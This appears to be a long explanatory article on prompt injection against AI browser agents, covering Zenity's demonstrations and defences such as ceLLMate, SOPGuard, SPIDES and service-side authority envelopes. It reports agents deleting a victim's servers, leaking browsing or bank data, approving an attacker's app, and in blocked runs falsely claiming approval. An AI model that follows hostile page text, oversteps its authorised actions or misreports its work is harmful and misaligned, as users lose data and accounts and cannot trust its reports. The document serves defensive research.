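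Besides causing bad recommendations, planted history led Gemini to delete running servers that the victim rented from Amazon Web Services. Notebookcheck links this deletion to localhost, but Zenity attributes it to the planted history. In Edge, the same technique leaked the user's entire browsing history to the attacker.

Google Cloud tells business customers that Chrome requires a person to approve any high-stakes action, such as finalising a contract or sending a mass email. Deleting a company's servers should count as one. Zenity claims that all its attacks worked without human intervention. If that was true of the server deletion, Chrome did not stop to ask for approval.

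Zenity believes the technique affects any browser agent that can read the browsing history. Firefox's Smart Window can, and Mozilla has chosen not to flag page titles as untrusted, so false entries might mislead its assistant too. But the assistant could not delete servers, because it cannot click buttons on web pages.

### How far to trust the demonstrations

Zenity has a commercial reason to alarm companies about browser agents. It announced $125 million in new funding in the week of the talk, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. But Google took the results seriously enough to fix the flaws and pay a reward.

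Zenity's summary also shows that attacks such as the reverse shell can work, but not how many attempts they took or how often they would work on other people's computers. In June, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how agents handle the boundaries between origins.

According to SC Media, Chrome was the only browser that did well. Zenity's researchers could not make Gemini interfere with local files and had difficulty getting it to open a malicious address. Chrome probably kept the agent itself away from local files. The reverse shell would still give an attacker access to them, likely because the code in Jupyter ran outside Chrome.

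Gulf News reports instead that the researchers considered Atlas's protections the most robust. The two reports may refer to different things, such as the strength of the model's safeguards and the damage that remained possible. The claim that Chrome did well comes from a journalist's summary of a talk, not from a scored comparison.

The two sets of tests are more convincing together than separately. The university researchers carefully measured what Gemini could read and do but had no injection that worked on it. Zenity had working injections but published less about its methods. In earlier tests, Trail of Bits also found signs of a lack of isolation between the agent and the sites it uses.

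Bargury scorns safeguards that rely on telling a model what not to do, and thinks a capable model will get around them. He prefers limits written into code. In his abstract, he acknowledges that some browser makers' fixed filters and requirements for human review made the attacks meaningfully harder. His assessment is useful evidence because he spent months trying to defeat these defenses, even though Zenity sells controls of its own.

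### The state of repair

Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw that Zenity reported to it, and it paid the researchers $1,000, SC Media reported. Google had offered up to 20 times that for a serious flaw in its agent. With these fixes, the exact attacks from the talk should no longer work in an up-to-date Chrome.

SC Media and CTech do not say whether Microsoft has closed Edge's route to pgAdmin or stopped planted history from misleading Copilot. According to SC Media, the other four companies variously answered that they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not think them worth fixing or already knew about them, but it does not say which of these answers Microsoft gave. CTech reports only that some companies issued fixes while others defended the behaviour as intended.

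Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files. The problems in Atlas and Claude in Chrome were still unfixed on the day of the talk, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Anthropic had classified the reports as "informative". OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, and was already withdrawing the browser.

Bargury told CTech that the problem is "not a bug we can patch away". Google's repairs closed particular routes, but an agent that can use several sites at once still has the access that the attacks exploited. Future attackers will look for routes that Zenity did not report.

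## From December 2025: limits enforced outside the model

Several groups of researchers have assumed that attackers will keep misleading the model. Rather than close one route at a time, they let the model propose any action and use ordinary code to decide which proposals take effect. Chrome's Origin Sets use the same idea, but a model chooses which sites go on the list.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how well such code stops attacks. They gave two small open models 13 tasks with tools for sending email, editing files and adjusting industrial equipment, and put hostile instructions in the material the models read. Their strictest checker gave each task only the permissions it needed. With it in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of its runs and the larger one in 84%, but the checker let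 through only 1.3% and 7.7%. Every action it let through came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and the attacker made it write a false one.

A looser checker, which only listed the tools a task could use, let through 42% and 67% of attacks, so the rules have to fit the task closely. A model-based detector combined with spotlighting stopped every attack on the larger model and let through 10% on the smaller one. But the attack texts were fixed in advance, so nobody rewrote them to get past the detector.

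### ceLLMate: rules for requests instead of clicks

Rules that closely fit a task are hard to write for a browser, because the same click can have different effects on different pages. ceLLMate, which Meng and colleagues released in December 2025, applies its rules to the requests that a page sends to its server. A request usually identifies the operation, however the agent reached the button. For example, on GitLab, a site where programmers store code, a particular request to an address ending in `/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a new login key to the account.

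ceLLMate needs a list that translates such requests into named actions, which its designers call an *agent sitemap*. They expect each site's developers to write one and publish it at a fixed address. For Ana's forum, part of it might look like this. (GET requests usually fetch something, and POST requests send data to the site.)

| Request | Action |
|---|---|
| GET `/thread/*` | Read a public thread |
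| POST `/thread/*/reply` | Post a reply |
| GET `/messages/*` | Read private messages |

The developers, a company's administrators or another trusted group then write *policies*, which allow an action, forbid it or allow it on a condition. In one of the designers' examples, an agent can place an Amazon order only if the total is at most $50. That rule alone would let the agent place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and permit only one order.

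When Ana types "Summarise this thread on my hobby forum", a language model predicts which sites the task needs and picks the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. The model receives only her request and the policy descriptions, so the hostile comment cannot influence its choice. A window shows Ana the selected policies, and she can change them before confirming. The permissions then stay fixed until she updates them herself.

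ceLLMate's prototype is a Chrome extension that checks each request from the agent's session against those permissions. In attack B, the comment misleads the agent into opening Ana's mail. The extension blocks the request because the task gave the agent no permissions there. It makes no difference whether the agent typed the address, followed a link or went through a search engine, the detour that had defeated simpler blocks.

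Unlike Origin Sets, the rules can also limit an agent to part of a site. An agent that only needs to summarise a public thread would not get permission to read Ana's private messages on the same forum.

### How well the rules work, and who writes them

Meng and colleagues tested how well three leading models choose policies on 209 tasks involving shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Each model chose exactly the right set in more than 94% of tasks in every category. On shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a price limit, the models got everything right 81% to 97% of the time.

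Some of the errors would only annoy a user, such as omitting permission to rename a list when the user had wanted it renamed. In others, the model granted more permissions than the task required. Ana could correct either kind in the confirmation window if she noticed it. ceLLMate at least requests her confirmation once, before the agent has read anything hostile, and the text in the window comes from her request and the policies.

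To test enforcement, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that each imitated an agent an attacker fully controlled. They gave ceLLMate ordinary GitLab tasks, such as commenting on a bug report, and then ran the scripts, which tried to steal access tokens, delete projects or add an attacker's login key. ceLLMate blocked all 12. The researchers chose goals that the policies prohibited, so the result shows that the enforcement code works but doesn't show whether developers would write adequate policies.

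The extension increased the time for a series of page visits from 13.9 seconds to between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds, an overhead of 7.25% to 15% depending on the length of the sitemap. Ana would hardly notice the delay because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

Writing the rules is a greater burden. The researchers compiled their GitLab sitemap by hand, with 51 entries. A site must list every action that matters for security and update the list whenever one changes. If the sitemap is wrong or incomplete, only the protections already in the browser and model remain. Meng and colleagues note that developers already maintain comparable files, such as instructions for search engines, and suggest that volunteers could help, as they do with ad-blocker lists. The researchers also hope to generate sitemaps automatically for sites built with the same software. That would help the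 owner of a hobby forum, who may have installed a standard package without reading its code.

ceLLMate also costs some convenience. It refuses requests that don't name a site, so Ana would have to write "buy a coffee maker on Amazon" instead of "buy a coffee maker". It rejects open-ended instructions such as "follow the commands on this page" too, because no small set of permissions fits them. These are sensible refusals, but some people want an agent precisely so that they don't have to specify every step.

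ceLLMate's designers acknowledge that it cannot prevent the misuse of an action it permits. If Ana asks the agent to check her bank balance and then reply to the forum thread, ceLLMate has to allow both. It doesn't record where the text of the reply came from, so a hostile comment could get the agent to post her balance.

### SOPBench: private data in the agent's history

Wang and colleagues studied this kind of leak in June 2026. Their benchmark, SOPBench, uses ten types of site with private information (*sources*), including banks, email and pharmacies, and five places where the information could end up (*sinks*): X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. This gives 50 source-sink pairs. Most of the pages are imitations containing invented people.

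In the main test, the agent first completes an ordinary task that requires private information from the source page. It then goes to the sink page for another ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. That page contains hostile instructions to reveal what the agent saw earlier. The attacker doesn't have to make the agent open the bank's site, because the data is already in the agent's history. This is easier for the attacker than attack B, but people who use one agent all day will often create the same conditions.

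The researchers tested five agents and ran the three open-source ones, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, 100 times on each pair. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the scores leave out partial leaks and paraphrases.

The bank paired with Reddit is the closest match to Ana's case. The table gives the violation rates for BrowserOS, first with attack text the researchers wrote by hand, then with text another model had improved through repeated trials.

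| Model used in BrowserOS | Handwritten text | Improved text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% | 69% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 65% |

GPT-5.4 resisted the handwritten text best, but much of its advantage disappeared when the attacker could practise.

There is less evidence on the two commercial products, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. A person had to operate them, so the researchers ran each pair only three times and used only handwritten text. Atlas leaked the bank data to the Reddit page in two of three runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 99%. The total across all 50 pairs is more informative, with Atlas leaking data in 99 of 150 runs.

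SOPBench did not include Chrome, Edge or Firefox. One version of Comet used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with Comet's safeguards instead of Chrome's, so its results cannot be applied to Chrome's auto browse.

BrowserOS also leaked data in every run (a rate of 1.00) of one test with no attacker involved. This happened only when the private page was in a frame inside the sink page and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page into one of its text boxes. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained hostile text, the researchers saw no leaks. Many banks prevent other sites from framing their pages, so the 1.00 rate is weak evidence that Ana's balance would leak.

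### SOPGuard follows Ana's balance

The same researchers built a defence called SOPGuard into BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels the text the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from, and checks those labels before the agent writes anything.

Suppose Ana asks her agent whether she can afford a lens that costs 300. The agent reads her balance, 2,418, on the bank's page and tells her she would have 2,118 left. She then asks it to thank a member in the forum thread. The hostile comment in that thread contains an instruction for the agent to include her financial details.

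| What the agent does | What SOPGuard records or checks | Origin labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 2,418 on the bank's page | Stores the page text | Bank |
| Works out that 2,118 would remain | Stores the new figure and what it came from | Bank |
| Reads the thread | Stores the thread's text | Forum |
| Prepares a reply that mentions the 2,118 | Finds the sources of the reply | Bank and forum |
| Tries to type the reply into the forum | Compares the labels with the forum's origin | "Bank" does not match |

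SOPGuard then pauses the agent and shows a window warning that data from the bank's origin is about to go to the forum's. Ana can press Approve or Deny. If she presses Deny, the agent doesn't type the reply.

SOPGuard reads a page's origin and compares two labels deterministically, but it can't trace the source of new text that way, because 2,118 doesn't appear anywhere on the bank's page. Instead, it prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier entries it used. If the model wrongly names only the thread as the reply's source, the labels match and the balance leaks.

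A purely deterministic alternative would label each new text with every origin in the agent's history. The labels would always include the bank, but the agent would also need approval to write "thank you" on the forum. Wang and colleagues rejected this approach because of such false alarms. They compared the model's labels with those of human annotators, using a score that equals 1 when the two sets are identical. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from up to ten origins, while GPT-5.4-mini did worse.

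SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on the benchmark to 0.00. When the researchers also aimed their attack text at the labelling step, slightly more attacks succeeded, but the attacker needed many more attempts. The researchers think someone may find a stronger attack.

Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer with SOPGuard, and the agents completed about as many as before. The largest increase was from 54.9 to 58.1 seconds. The researchers note that the extra calls to the model also cost money, but they don't say how much.

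They also tested five detectors that look for hostile text in the page, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. On the Reddit pages, WebSentinel caught every attack but flagged 27% of harmless pages, and BrowseSafe missed 61% of the attacks.

### Will Ana read the question?

If Ana presses Approve without reading the window, the forum receives her balance. SOPBench would not count this as a violation, because Wang and colleagues treat an approved transfer as one the user made herself. The rate of 0.00 therefore gives no information about users who approve everything.

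Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software professionals handle such requests, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust.

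The wording of an approval request affects users' decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's stated instructions. Participants who saw a conventional request with a short description approved 55.0% of the harmful actions. Those who instead saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and one sentence on the combined effect (for example, that an attachment contained data the user had wanted to keep private) approved 24.2%.

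Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log of the same facts brought the rate down to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the organised version could be due to chance. But with the better requests, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and participants approved slightly fewer of the harmless actions, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

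The study probably overstates how well all the designs work. Half of the requests were harmful and each person made only 12 decisions, whereas Ana might see one harmful request after hundreds of harmless ones. Even so, about one in four harmful requests got through the best version.

SOPGuard's window already shows Ana the two most useful facts, the bank and the forum. It would be better if it also showed the sentence about her remaining money. She is more likely to read the window if she rarely sees one, which depends on how many harmless transfers trigger it.

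Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested this with their own version of SOPGuard on 28 imitation websites. SOPGuard asked for approval only 0.22 times per completed task on average. But in one harmless task, the agent had to look up a product's price on one site and check a discount on another. This meant carrying the product's name across, and SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, so people who often compare prices would soon learn to press Approve.

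### When the leak stays on one site

Zverev and colleagues also tested an attack in which a private message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so their labels matched and SOPGuard never prompted for approval. The agent published the address in all 25 runs.

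Ana's forum has the same weakness, because her private messages share an origin with the public thread.

Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks in the study succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. This doesn't contradict the 0.00 that Wang and colleagues measured, because SOPBench contains only leaks between origins, while Zverev and colleagues also included leaks within a site and harmful actions such as purchases. For most attacks, they also assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the model's output as soon as it reads hostile text. Several of these researchers work at Microsoft, and they were presenting a competing defence, but they have published their code and test sites.

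Their defence, SPIDES, lets a site's developers label which parts of a page they vouch for and which parts are private. Before the agent's main model reads the page, SPIDES replaces other people's comments and private data with placeholders such as `[var_2]`. A separate model, which has no tools, can summarise the hidden text without the main model seeing it. Ana could get her summary this way, and the hostile comment could not direct the agent.

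If the main model needs to read a hidden comment, SPIDES reveals it but treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by the commenter. The agent then needs Ana's approval to click anything on a site where she might have an account. In the recovery-address attack, the agent could type the address into the profile but could not click "Save changes" without her approval.

SPIDES stopped every attack in the tests, by design, as long as the labels are correct and the user refuses harmful requests. The researchers simulated an ideal user who always does. The protection also made the agent more demanding and more expensive:

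| | With SPIDES | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed task | 1.84 | 0.22 with SOPGuard |
| Estimated model cost per task | $0.37 to $1.42 | $0.17 to $0.66 with no defence |
| Tasks completed with GPT-5.6 Sol | About 86% | About 91% with no defence |

The agent using Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it, partly because hiding passwords and similar data kept the model provider's safety filters from blocking the task.

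SPIDES requires more work from web developers than ceLLMate does, because they have to label content inside their pages and not just list the actions a site offers. By default, SPIDES treats an unlabelled comment on a trusted site as trustworthy, so one forgotten label could let attack B through. Zverev and colleagues compare the work to adding descriptions for screen readers, which many sites already do.

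### The agent clicks "Approve"

Many services let a user give another company's app lasting access to an account by pressing a button on an approval page. If the agent presses that button for an attacker's app, the app can later collect data from the account without going through the agent or the browser.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) built two such situations with invented business services. In one, the user asks the agent to read a page about exporting bills and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page claims that an access review is blocking the work and recommends the default positive option. The note links to another origin, where an app called Billing Export Helper requests access to the user's account. The agent presses "Approve access".

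In the other situation, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide contains an instruction to register the attacker's address as a *webhook*, an address to which a service automatically sends new data. The agent enters the address on another site's settings page, and that site would from then on send the account's billing events to the attacker.

Hossen used an open-source agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Without a defence, the agent completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. When the page had a harmless note instead, the agent did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs. The attack text looked like an ordinary step in the work and used no obvious tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions.

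Hossen then added an instruction saying that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that page text was untrusted. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved access in 7 of 10 runs. The same instruction had reduced approvals to 1 in 10 on an earlier version of the pages, which had more explicit labels and used the usual technical terms for access requests.

He did not run SOPGuard, ceLLMate or Chrome's agent against these attacks, but their rules allow a reasonable prediction.

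| Defence | Approving the app | Registering the webhook |
|---|---|---|
| List of sites relevant to the task | Stops it if the list leaves out the approval site | Allows it, because the task needs the settings site |
| SOPGuard | Does not ask, because the agent presses a button and copies no text | Asks, because the address came from the guide, but would ask the same about a legitimate address |
| ceLLMate | Stops it if the sitemap includes the approval action | Probably refuses the whole task as too vague |

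Origin rules therefore give little protection when the task legitimately needs the site where the harm occurs. Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise the forum thread and email the summary to her sister, so her mail site has to be on the list. The hostile comment links to a page on the mail site where an app asks to read her mailbox, with text saying that the agent must approve the request to send the summary. The agent approves, and the attacker can now read all her mail instead of one message, even though the agent has not moved any private text between origins.

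### Checking the approval at the service

Hossen proposes a check at the service that receives the approval. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of exactly what the user's task authorises, which he calls the *authority envelope*. The list includes the app and account for access requests, and the full address for webhooks. Ana's request to email a summary authorises no app, so her envelope would be empty and the mail service would reject the approval, however persuasive the comment was.

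With this check in place, the agent followed the hostile note as readily as before. In 70 runs it sent 103 requests, retrying after some refusals, and the service rejected them all. *Let the Agent Do It?* also notes that agents look for another way to act when a user denies a request, so a limit has to block every attempt, whatever route the agent takes.

The envelopes in these attacks were empty, so the service could block them by refusing every request. Other tests checked whether it could tell allowed requests from disallowed ones. When the user's task named the app and account or the webhook address, the action went through in all 73 runs. In another test, the task named one account and the page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected each request. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch itself and submitted nothing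 in eight runs.

The experiment gave the service a correct envelope, but producing one is the hard part in practice. Hossen's program could derive an envelope only from the two sentence forms used in the tests, and it treated any other request as authorising nothing. A version for ordinary language would make mistakes. A real mail provider would also need to know that an agent was controlling the session, and to have a way of receiving the envelope that web pages could not tamper with.

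Users lose some convenience too. The request "Complete any pending setup tasks" does not authorise any particular address, so the service would reject a legitimate webhook as well as the attacker's. The user would have to repeat the request with the address in it. Hossen did not measure how often users would need to do this.

The rejected attacks still affected what the agent told its user. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs with the approval page, the agent's final answer recommended approving the access review as a next step, and in two more the agent claimed to have already approved it. A user who followed that advice would approve the review herself, under her own authority. Hossen therefore recommends showing users the service's decision directly instead of relying on the agent's summary.
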